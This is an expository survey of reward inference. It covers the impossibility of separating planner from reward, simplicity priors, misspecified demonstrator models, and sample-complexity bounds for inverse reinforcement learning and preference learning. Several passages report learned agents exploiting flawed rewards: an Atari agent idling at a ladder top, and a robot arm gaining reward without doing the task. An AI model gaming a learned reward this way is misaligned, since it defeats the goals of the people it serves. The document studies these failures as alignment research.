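For any reward and its negative, the machine's losses under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one loss is half the gap or more. In the three-room building with the door shut, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in A, the largest possible loss is 18, which occurs when one room is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and the machine settles in the wrong one. A machine that chooses its room by a coin toss has an expected loss of 9 under either reward, and no policy can guarantee less.

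### Three short explanations

A simplicity prior is the standard way to avoid results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by $K_L(p, R)$, its Kolmogorov complexity in a language $L$. For any policy, they then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit it but provide no useful information about anyone's goals.

The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ outputs the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ for every reward, so it fits the behaviour when paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits the behaviour when paired with the reward $R_\pi$, which is 1 for the action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it fits the behaviour when paired with $-R_\pi$.

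Suppose the demonstrator in the three rooms is an optimal planner who gets one point for each step in B. The table compares this true pair with the degenerate pairs and a pair that reverses every sign. It leaves out C, where she has no choice.

| Planner and reward | Stay in A | A to B | Stay in B | B to A | What a machine does if it maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one point in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Goes to B and stays |
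| Indifferent, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy, $R_\pi$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Copies her |
| Anti-greedy, $-R_\pi$ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Settles in A |
| Worst possible, minus one point in B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Settles in A |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, but they differ on how rational she is. Under the greedy pair she never makes a mistake, and under the last pair she always makes the worst available choice.

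### Why the short explanations are nearly the shortest

The proof that these pairs are simple starts with six operations on planners, rewards and policies:

1. attach the zero reward to a planner;
2. attach the greedy planner to a reward;
3. apply a planner to a reward, which gives a policy;
4. reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward;
5. turn a policy into the planner that always outputs it;
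6. turn a policy into the reward that pays 1 for following it.

Here the negative of a planner is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so the two minus signs in step 4 cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

Chains of these steps turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$, turning $\pi$ into a planner gives $p_\pi$, and attaching the zero reward completes the indifferent pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if none of the chains that lead to the three degenerate pairs, nor the sign reversal on its own, ever lengthens the shortest program by more than $c$ bits. Now let $(p, R)$ be the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. In a $c$-reasonable language,

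$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c,$$

and the same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. All three therefore lie within $c$ bits of the minimum.

The argument for the sign reversal is shorter still. Reversing both signs adds at most $c$ bits, and doing it again restores the original pair, so

$$|K_L(-p, -R) - K_L(p, R)| \le c.$$

Program length cannot separate a reward from its negative by more than this constant, however much data the observer has.

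Both results are theorems about $c$-reasonable languages. The claim that ordinary languages are $c$-reasonable for a small $c$ is informal but plausible, since each operation takes a few lines of code. A few bits can still matter, because a prior that halves a pair's weight with each extra bit gives a pair ten bits shorter about a thousand times the weight. But nothing ensures that the true pair is the shorter one. Control engineers usually write costs for a planner to minimise, so the negated pair could easily be shorter in a language built around their conventions.

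### A one-line reward has the same problem

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a human's true planner and reward are more complex than the degenerate pairs, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. If they are right, a simplicity prior would assign higher probability to these wrong answers than to the true pair.

One argument is that a full account of human bias must be detailed. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A planner has to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains the same effect, so this detail need not make the planner-reward pair longer than the policy.

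The conjecture requires information beyond the policy, and a second argument addresses this requirement. People disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, and in another, some people changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. Each reasonable decomposition of the policy therefore depends on choices that the policy does not determine. It is hard to say how much information these choices add, because picking one decomposition out of a thousand takes only ten bits. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method without success, which is fairly weak evidence.

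For a simple goal, the conjecture may well be false. If a robot with an ordinary planning algorithm gets a point for each step in room 417 of the ten-thousand-room building, the true pair is probably about as short as possible. The two theorems still apply, because neither depends on the length of the true reward. "Minus one point in room 417", paired with a planner that minimizes total reward, is just as short and fits the robot's behavior equally well.

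The indifferent pair is also short in this example. The shortest program for the indifferent planner contains the number 417 and a route-finding algorithm, and it computes the robot's policy from them instead of storing the policy as a table. It then outputs a reward of zero. A search for short programs might well find the right code, but it could not determine which part of the code to call the reward.

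### Counting running time and balancing the two parts

One objection is that the greedy pair wastes time. To compare the actions in a room, the greedy planner must evaluate $R_\pi$ for each of them, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again. A measure that counts running time as well as length might rule the pair out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures:

$$Kt_L(p,R) = \min\{\ell(\alpha_p) + \ell(\alpha_R) + \log t\}, \qquad KT_L(p,R) = \min\{\ell(\alpha_p) + \ell(\alpha_R) + t\}.$$

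Here $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward, $\ell$ is a program's length, and $t$ is the two programs' combined running time.

Neither measure penalizes the indifferent pair, because its planner never uses the reward and takes about as long as the policy itself. For the greedy pair, the logarithm in $Kt_L$ keeps the penalty for wasted time small. With three actions the time triples, which adds about 1.6 bits. The penalty is substantial under $KT_L$, but the planner can avoid it if it can read the reward's source code. It checks whether that code is just a wrapper around a policy and, if so, runs the policy once and copies its action. This changes the running time but not the output. The paper briefly sketches this proof.

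Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner is no better, because the zero reward is the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner. In a note introducing Armstrong's informal version, Rohin Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as only suggestive for other complexity penalties.

Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to have comparable complexity. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all its complexity in one part. Armstrong and Mindermann dismiss the idea in a footnote, arguing that one could divide the states into two groups by some simple rule and use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other, which would spread the complexity over both parts.

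In the three-room example, one such mixture has the demonstrator leave A out of habit and stay in B for a reward of 1, while another has her leave A for a reward of 1 and stay in B out of habit. A machine that maximises the second reward would walk back and forth between the rooms forever, collecting the reward each time it left A.

This reply is weaker in larger buildings. If the true reward is a point in room 417, describing the behaviour in only the even-numbered rooms, or only the odd-numbered ones, takes about as much code as describing it in all of them. Both parts of the mixed pair then need the route-finding algorithm and the number 417. A single program for the pair can share this code, but $Kt_L$ measures the parts separately and adds their lengths, so the mixture's total is about twice the policy's. A designer could use this difference to reject the mixture.

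Requiring the planner and reward to have balanced complexity has two other problems that are harder to avoid. First, negating both hardly changes the complexity of either, so the negated pair passes any test of balance that the true pair passes. Second, the requirement would reject the true pair when the goal is simple. For example, if a person wants to be in room 417, their reward function takes only a few dozen bits to describe, while their planner includes every quirk of human decision-making.

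### Assumptions about people

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a mistake and which goals are likely.

In their example, a hand of poker, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure might tell them apart, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and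 calls when they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are poor. But since neurons aren't labelled with what they represent, this works only if the reader already knows what the variables in the procedure stand for.

In the three-room example, two modest assumptions let the designer infer that $R(B) > R(A)$. The first is that the demonstrator does better than someone who acts at random. This excludes the zero reward, under which everyone does equally well, and both pairs in which she seeks the lowest reward. The second is that the reward depends only on the room. This excludes $R_\pi$, which gives two actions in A different rewards. But neither assumption comes from the demonstrator's behaviour, and the first can be false for real people. A gambler who loses money every week is doing worse than random at keeping it, so an observer who makes the first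 assumption must conclude that he wants something else.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming one, working in small gridworlds. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Shah and colleagues' methods, which trained a neural network on known rewards and the matching policies to imitate the demonstrator's planning. Given a new policy, the method then searched for the reward that would make the network produce that policy. Another version had no known rewards and estimated the planner and the reward together. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect.

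### How wrong the planner can be

A perfect planner may be unnecessary if a slightly wrong one leads to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simple test for robustness to a wrong planner. If the assumed planner $f$ identifies rewards up to equivalence when it is correct, it tolerates a demonstrator who follows a different planner $g$ exactly when

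$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for all } R,$$

where $t$ is some transformation that always turns a reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator must behave just as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward.

Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is passes the test, because it leaves the order of all policies the same. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 5$ and the observer assumes $\beta = 1$, the observer multiplies all her rewards by five, so one point in B becomes five. Mistaking a demonstrator who seeks the lowest reward for one who seeks the highest fails the test, because it reverses the sign of the reward and therefore the order of the policies.

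If a designer only needs the best policies to be right, assuming noisy rationality works as long as the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often, as Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the result. This is because the inferred reward makes the most frequent action in each state the best one. If a demonstrator prefers B but heads for it only 55% of the time, for whatever reason, the observer still infers her preference correctly. But if laziness keeps her in A 60% of the time, the observer gets her preference backwards, and more data only makes the observer more certain of the mistake.

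A preference for simple rewards doesn't improve this tolerance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if every reward is possible, and the learned reward must be equivalent to the true one, a planner tolerates the same errors whatever rule the learner uses to choose among the rewards that fit. The thesis also proves that, under a STARC distance, no planner that responds continuously to rewards is robust to every small change in behaviour, because a small change can reverse a weak preference. Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ prefers B by only 0.01. A habit that lowers her chance of choosing B from 50.2% to 49.7% reverses the inferred preference, and a STARC distance treats the reversal as a large error because it ignores the size of rewards. The thesis notes that assumptions about the true reward could rule such cases out.

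Hong and colleagues measure the error in the planner by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$ and assume that the data would identify the true parameters $\theta^*$ if the planner were right. One of their theorems is discouraging. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any dataset and any assumed planner there is a true planner that lies arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still produces an inferred reward $\tilde\theta$ with

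$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 > \tfrac12 \max_{\theta, \theta'} \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2.$$

The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. A steering angle of 12.3 degrees might become very likely while 12.2 and 12.4 stay as unlikely as before. This hardly changes the planner overall, but it greatly changes the probability the planner assigns to the data. It is difficult to imagine a human bias that works this way, as the paper notes.

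Their second theorem excludes such cases by requiring both planners to be strongly log-concave in the parameters, with a constant $C > 0$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

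where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the one that the assumed planner predicts for the true reward, and the average on the right is over the states she visits. Suppose B is worth 1 more than A, so the maximum causal entropy planner predicts that she chooses B 71% of the time, but a habit of dawdling lowers this to 65%. The observer then infers a difference of 0.69 instead of 1, a squared error of about 0.10. If the difference is known to lie between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 0.17 and the bound is also about 0.10. The machine still goes to B.

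Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the planner did not cause large errors in the reward in simulations with artificial biases or in a Lunar Lander game with a bias taken from human players. They also describe a simple navigation task where the log-concavity condition fails.

The standard planners may not be close enough to real behaviour for this to help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did, both in random environments and in a driving task. In one gridworld, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards and goes for it. The observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the farther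 reward can't be much larger.

### Demonstrators with declared limits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the planner. They assume only a limit on how much each demonstrator falls short. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $r$ is feasible if

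$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where the maximum is over all behaviours possible in the environment and $\epsilon_k$ is the declared limit. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set.

In the three rooms, suppose the reward is split between staying in A and staying in B, and the demonstrator goes straight to B and stays there. If she is optimal, A's share is at most 47%. If she may instead fall short of optimal by up to a declared limit of 0.1, A's share could be as high as 53%, so the observer can no longer be sure that she prefers B. The observer can still rule out that she cares only about staying in A, because her shortfall would then be 1.

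Several poor demonstrators can together reveal what none of them knows. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The researchers scored each learned reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short, under that reward, of the best possible behaviour, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL, which fits one reward to the pooled data, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. In another experiment, each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the twentieth knew them all. With all 20 demonstrators, their method scored 0.002 and maximum entropy IRL scored 0.330.

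A similar test had a language model with 1.5 billion parameters solve arithmetic problems by calling tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly. The learned model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The method needs the limits $\epsilon_k$, which behaviour alone can't provide. When they are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. The feasible set still contains the constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues take the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline, such as a policy that acts at random. This relies on the assumption that people do better than chance. Simplicity plays no part in the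 choice, and the paper lists sparse rewards alongside degenerate ones as solutions to avoid, because they may fail to separate the demonstrators from worse behaviour.

### Learning from labelled rewards

If someone can collect examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it, the observer can learn the connection directly. In Schwarzer and colleagues' method, one neural network turns a set of trajectories $T$ into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state $s$. Training minimises the average squared error

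$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(s, f(T)) - R(s))^2\big]$$

over many tasks with known rewards. The method never represents a planner. It can learn from a demonstrator who always does the opposite of what she wants, because the labels show which way the sign goes.

They prove that, with unlimited data, the prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards given the behaviour, and that a policy optimal for this average has the highest expected return achievable given that behaviour. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

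The method was tested on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Most experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. A score of 1 means the trained arm reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer. In the hardest class of demonstrations for both tasks, the arm circled around a point that was not the goal.

| Task and demonstrations | Learned reward | True reward | Imitation methods |
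|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, from circling the wrong place | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0 or below |
| Pick up and place an object, from circling the wrong place | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0 or below |
| Pick up and place an object, from gestures towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0 or below |

None of the gestures involved picking anything up, so no method that copies behaviour could have learned the task from them. On the gridworld benchmark by Shah and colleagues, the method also matched or beat their version with known rewards for every kind of demonstrator.

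The simpler reward took much less data to learn. With only 80 training tasks and 1,000 labelled states in each, the method scored 0.79 on reaching but 0.27 on picking and placing. The reward for picking and placing is more complex because it combines precise guidance for the grasp with a sudden large bonus for success. Most of the gap probably comes from learning the reward, since policies trained on the true rewards did almost equally well on both tasks, although the tasks also differ in other ways. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the arm might go, the method sometimes learned rewards that the arm could exploit without doing the task.

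Here the labels provide the information that normative assumptions provided before. In the experiments, the labels came from the simulator. With people, a researcher could assign goals, record how subjects pursue them, and then apply the trained model when the same people pursue their own goals. That would assume that people have the same biases when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing assigned ones.

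### Mistaking means for ends

Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward's parameters, but they don't bound regret in unknown environments because some environments amplify small errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a very simple environment that amplifies a small error people easily make.

The environment has three states. An agent in the common state, which is worth 0, can try to move on, and succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. This takes it to the instrumental state, which is worth −1, where it can stay or move on to the terminal state. The terminal state is worth a large amount $M$, but the agent then returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and earns an average of

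$$\frac{\epsilon (M - 1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

per step. The worst policy stays in the instrumental state for ever and earns −1 per step.

The instrumental state is unpleasant but valuable, since it leads straight to the terminal state. Suppose the learned reward mixes the two properties:

$$\hat r = (1 - b)\, r + b\, V_*,$$

where $V_*$ is the long-run value of each state relative to the average and $b$ is the degree of confusion. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the values are 0, 16.8 and 18.9 if we set the common state to zero. Once $b$ exceeds about 0.13, staying in the instrumental state earns the most learned reward, and the machine adopts the worst policy there is. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $b = 0.0021$ is enough. The learned reward for the instrumental state is then about 1 instead of −1, an error of 2 on a scale that runs to 1,000. Marklund and colleagues prove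 that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

Unlike potential shaping, this error lets an agent gain reward by standing still. It also differs from mistaking the optimal advantage for the reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the learner recovers the advantage exactly.

The confusion arises from assuming the wrong planner. The usual model of comparisons counts only the reward within each clip, but people may also count how promising its final state is. Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual method, given unlimited data, then learns $V_*$ itself, up to a constant, if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states. In their environment, the resulting machine follows the worst policy for any $\epsilon$ below 1 if $M$ exceeds a threshold,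 which is only about 1.08 for $\epsilon = 1/15$.

Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The danger is greatest when an agent can seldom return to high-reward states but can remain in states that merely lead to them. Marklund and colleagues have proved this only for their own example and leave a general theorem to future work. The true reward in that example consists of three numbers, but its simplicity does not prevent the error.

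## How much data a simple reward needs, and what low error guarantees

So far, simplicity has mostly failed to help an observer with unlimited data. Real observers have limited data, and one theorem shows that a short description reduces how much they need.

### The Occam bound

*Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987) showed that a class is learnable in polynomial time if some polynomial-time method finds a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations. The number of observations needed follows from a counting argument, which Kearns and Vazirani (1994) explain in a textbook chapter also called "Occam's Razor". Here is the argument applied to pairwise comparisons.

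A person looks at $m$ pairs of clips, which a computer draws independently from some large collection, and marks the clip with the higher total reward each time. She never makes a mistake. The learner has a list of $N$ candidate rewards, fixed in advance, and picks one that agrees with all her answers. Call a candidate bad if it would disagree with her on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the collection. A bad candidate agrees with one random answer with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ answers with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one bad candidate survives is no larger than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so it is below $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the learner needs

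$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

the form in which Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, state the bound for finite classes. If $k$ bits are enough to write down any candidate, there are at most $2^k$ of them, and

$$m \ge \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For rewards of 100 bits, an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, this comes to $(69.3 + 3.0)/0.01$, or about 7,200 comparisons. For 1,000 bits it is about 69,600. (Including all shorter programs at most doubles $N$, which adds at most 70 comparisons.) Each extra bit of description adds about 69 comparisons at this accuracy. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 390.

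The learner doesn't have to find the shortest reward. Kearns and Vazirani allow the hypothesis to be longer than the true one, and even to grow with the number of examples, as long as it grows more slowly than that number. A reward that just stores the person's answers in a table fits them perfectly, but it grows as fast as the data and is unlikely to predict new answers.

One of the bound's assumptions is that the true reward is in the class, but this only ensures that some reward in the class fits the answers. If a 100-bit reward fits all 7,200 answers, the guarantee holds even when the true reward is much longer. The guarantee is about predicting further answers, so it isn't evidence that the short reward is the true one.

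The pairs must also be independent, and future pairs must come from the same collection. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, describe the theory as a constrained setting for this reason, and because it requires noiseless samples. Sakakibara, in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, likewise points out how strongly the original results depend on perfect data. People who compare clips are not perfect. If the person is noisily rational, probably no candidate fits all her answers, and the learner has to settle for the one with the fewest disagreements. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, plus the same union bound) then guarantees an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's after

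$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

comparisons. For 100 bits and the same accuracy and confidence, that is 1.46 million, about 200 times as many as before. This is a worst case, and one can do better when the noise has a known form, but the figure of 7,200 is clearly a best case. It also assumes that the learner can find a reward that fits, which may take far more computing time than anyone has.

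### Few candidates, simple or not

The derivation used the number of candidates, not their simplicity. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd class of rules. It numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the number of data points. Nearly all these rules are very long programs, but there are so few of them that one that fits the data is as trustworthy as a short one would be. Similarly, learning from any set of $2^{100}$ reward functions chosen in advance also takes about 7,200 comparisons, however complicated the functions are.

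A sharper bound from Li and colleagues supports this reading. It replaces the length of the learner's answer with the number of bits needed to describe that answer to someone who already knows the truth. In their example, a DNA sequence of three billion letters is assembled from random fragments of 500 letters. The usual assembly method can go wrong in comparatively few ways, and counting only those errors cuts the number of fragments in the bound by a factor of about seven.

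A short description reduces the data needed because there are few short descriptions. This helps a designer who is sure, before seeing any data, that the goal has a 100-bit program in her chosen language. If she is wrong, she will probably find out, because no short reward will fit the data. The benefit doesn't depend on true goals tending to be short, and the bound gives no reason to expect that they do.

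### The same count for demonstrations

The argument carries over to demonstrations if the observer knows the environment and the planner. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows how she breaks ties. Each candidate reward then predicts one action in every state, so $2^k$ rewards give at most $2^k$ policies. About 7,200 independent decisions are enough to find a 100-bit reward that predicts 99% of her decisions in the same kind of situation. The steps of a single walk aren't independent, so a walk of 7,200 steps doesn't count as 7,200 examples.

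The published bounds for IRL look quite different, because their goals are more ambitious and they take less for granted. Metelli and colleagues want the whole feasible reward set, with every entry of every reward accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and their observer has to learn where actions lead. They prove that any algorithm that achieves this needs a number of queries of order

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

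in some environments. $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Each query samples where a chosen action leads. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$, since the observer can pool queries from different steps.

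The theorem gives explicit constants, so we can calculate the bound for a specific case. With a 10×10 grid, five actions, a 20-step task and transition probabilities that don't change, the hardest environment of this size needs at least 870,000 queries on average to reach an error of 0.1 with 99% confidence. Metelli and colleagues also show that querying every state, action and step equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

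The formula does not include the length of the true reward, and could not include it, because two demonstrators who behave alike have the same feasible set even if one's reward is ten bits long and the other's is ten thousand.

The difficulty in the proof comes from learning the transitions, which takes all the queries because the observer knows the demonstrator's policy from the start. In one of the two constructions, every action leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except one, which reaches the good state slightly more often. The demonstrator never takes that action, so a reward that makes her choice optimal has to penalise it. The observer must therefore find out which of the $A$ actions it is, and this produces the $\log(1/\delta)$ term. In the other construction, each action shifts the probabilities of about $S$ next states up or down by a small amount, and the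 observer must learn which of around $2^{S}$ possible patterns of shifts each action has.

The bracket therefore has the same form as the numerator of the Occam bound, a confidence term plus a number of bits, but its bits describe the environment instead of the reward. An observer who already has the floor plan and the policy can write down the feasible set without any queries.

### A sparse formulation

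Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a preference for simple rewards into the algorithm. Like Ng and Russell, they consider rewards that depend only on the state, and they look at the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats each alternative. They then choose the reward that minimises

$$\sum_s |R(s)| \quad \text{subject to every margin being at least } 1.$$

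The requirement on the margins excludes the zero reward, and the sum of absolute values is again meant to favour sparse ones.

Their guarantee assumes that some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 gives every margin a size of at least $\beta$. It also assumes that each state is reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least $\alpha$. Then

$$m \ge \frac{64}{\alpha\beta^2}\left(\frac{(S-1)\gamma + 1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2 \log\frac{4SA}{\delta}$$

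samples are enough, with probability $1-\delta$, for the learned reward to make the observed policy optimal in the true environment. They summarise the growth as $S^2 \log(SA)$. It is faster in practice, because under any single way of taking the first step $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/S$, which adds another factor of $S$.

The number of non-zero rewards doesn't appear in this formula either, because the proof relies on the reward's total size being small. If errors in the estimated transitions change the coefficients in the margins by at most $e$, a learned reward $\hat R$ has true margins of at least $1 - e\sum_s|\hat R(s)|$. The algorithm keeps that sum, the reward's total size, below $1/(\beta - e)$, so all the margins stay non-negative as long as $e \le \beta/2$. One unit of reward in a single square adds as much to the sum as a hundredth of a unit in each of 100 squares.

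The method can't return some of the simplest goals. One example is a reward of one point for each step spent in the top right corner of an open grid. Moving right and moving up are then usually equally good, so the demonstrator's move has zero margin over the other and the true reward violates the constraint. With perfect knowledge of the transitions, the algorithm must return a different reward, such as one that makes the demonstrator's usual route strictly better.

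*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by the same two researchers, establishes a minimum data requirement. According to Metelli and colleagues' summary, identifying a reward in a finite set of alternatives takes on the order of $S \log S$ trajectories when there are two actions. The alternatives are specially constructed environments, each paired with a reward, and the observer again has to tell the environments apart. The bound includes no measure of how simple the rewards are.

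### Where a smaller class does help

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound in which the size of the class does appear. Their observer can't query states at will. She has a fixed set of recorded episodes, generated by some behaviour policy, with information about what the demonstrator would do along the way. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes that is enough is of order

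$$\frac{H^4 S\, C^\star \log \mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient $C^\star$ measures how well the episodes cover the behaviour on which the observer will judge the learned rewards. If the episodes come from the demonstrator and the observer judges the rewards on the demonstrator's own behaviour, $C^\star$ is 1 and one factor of $H$ disappears.

Apart from $\log\mathcal{N}$, this is close to the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder in this setting. The extra factor arises because the observer has to get every candidate reward right at once. If the rewards are unrestricted, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is of order $S$. For a finite class, it is at most the logarithm of the number of members. If the class has ten thousand members, one for each room in the large building, that logarithm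 is 9.2, so the data requirement is lower than for unrestricted rewards by a factor of about a thousand. The other factor of $S$ remains because the observer still has to learn how the environment works.

However, $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of value functions needed to approximate all those in the class, not the number of rewards, and the observer must specify the class before she knows the environment. A reward of one point for being in room 417 has a short description, but its value function falls with walking distance to the room, which depends on the building's walls and doors. Without a floor plan, the observer can't list the value functions that belong to short rewards. She needs less data if she can restrict the value functions directly, for instance because she knows that they are weighted sums of a few known quantities.

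The clearest case in which simplicity of the reward itself reduces the data is sparse preference learning. When someone chooses a smartphone, thousands of attributes differ between the models, but perhaps only the price, the camera and the interface matter to her. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that at most $k$ of the weights are non-zero. The person compares pairs and answers noisily. If $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two options in pair $i$, and $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and estimated weights, the error is

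$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, x_i\big\rangle^2,$$

the mean squared mistake in the difference in reward over the $n$ pairs.

The best achievable error is of order $d/n$ without sparsity and $k\log(d/k)/n$ with it. Yao and colleagues prove that an estimator reaches the sparse rate. They also prove that no estimator can do better, given enough comparisons and features that vary in every direction. With $k = 10$ relevant features out of $d = 10{,}000$, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 69, so sparsity reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly 145, ignoring constants. Increasing $d$ to a million raises $k\log(d/k)$ only to about 115.

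Counting bits makes the logarithm plausible. There are about $2^{111}$ ways to pick 10 features out of 10,000, and each comparison provides at most one bit, so any method needs at least about 111 comparisons to find the right ten reliably. Noise and unknown weights raise that number. The paper's upper bound is far higher because of its constants. With the paper's values for the standard logistic model, the bound guarantees an error of 0.01 in this example only after about nine million comparisons, so its rate is more informative than the total.

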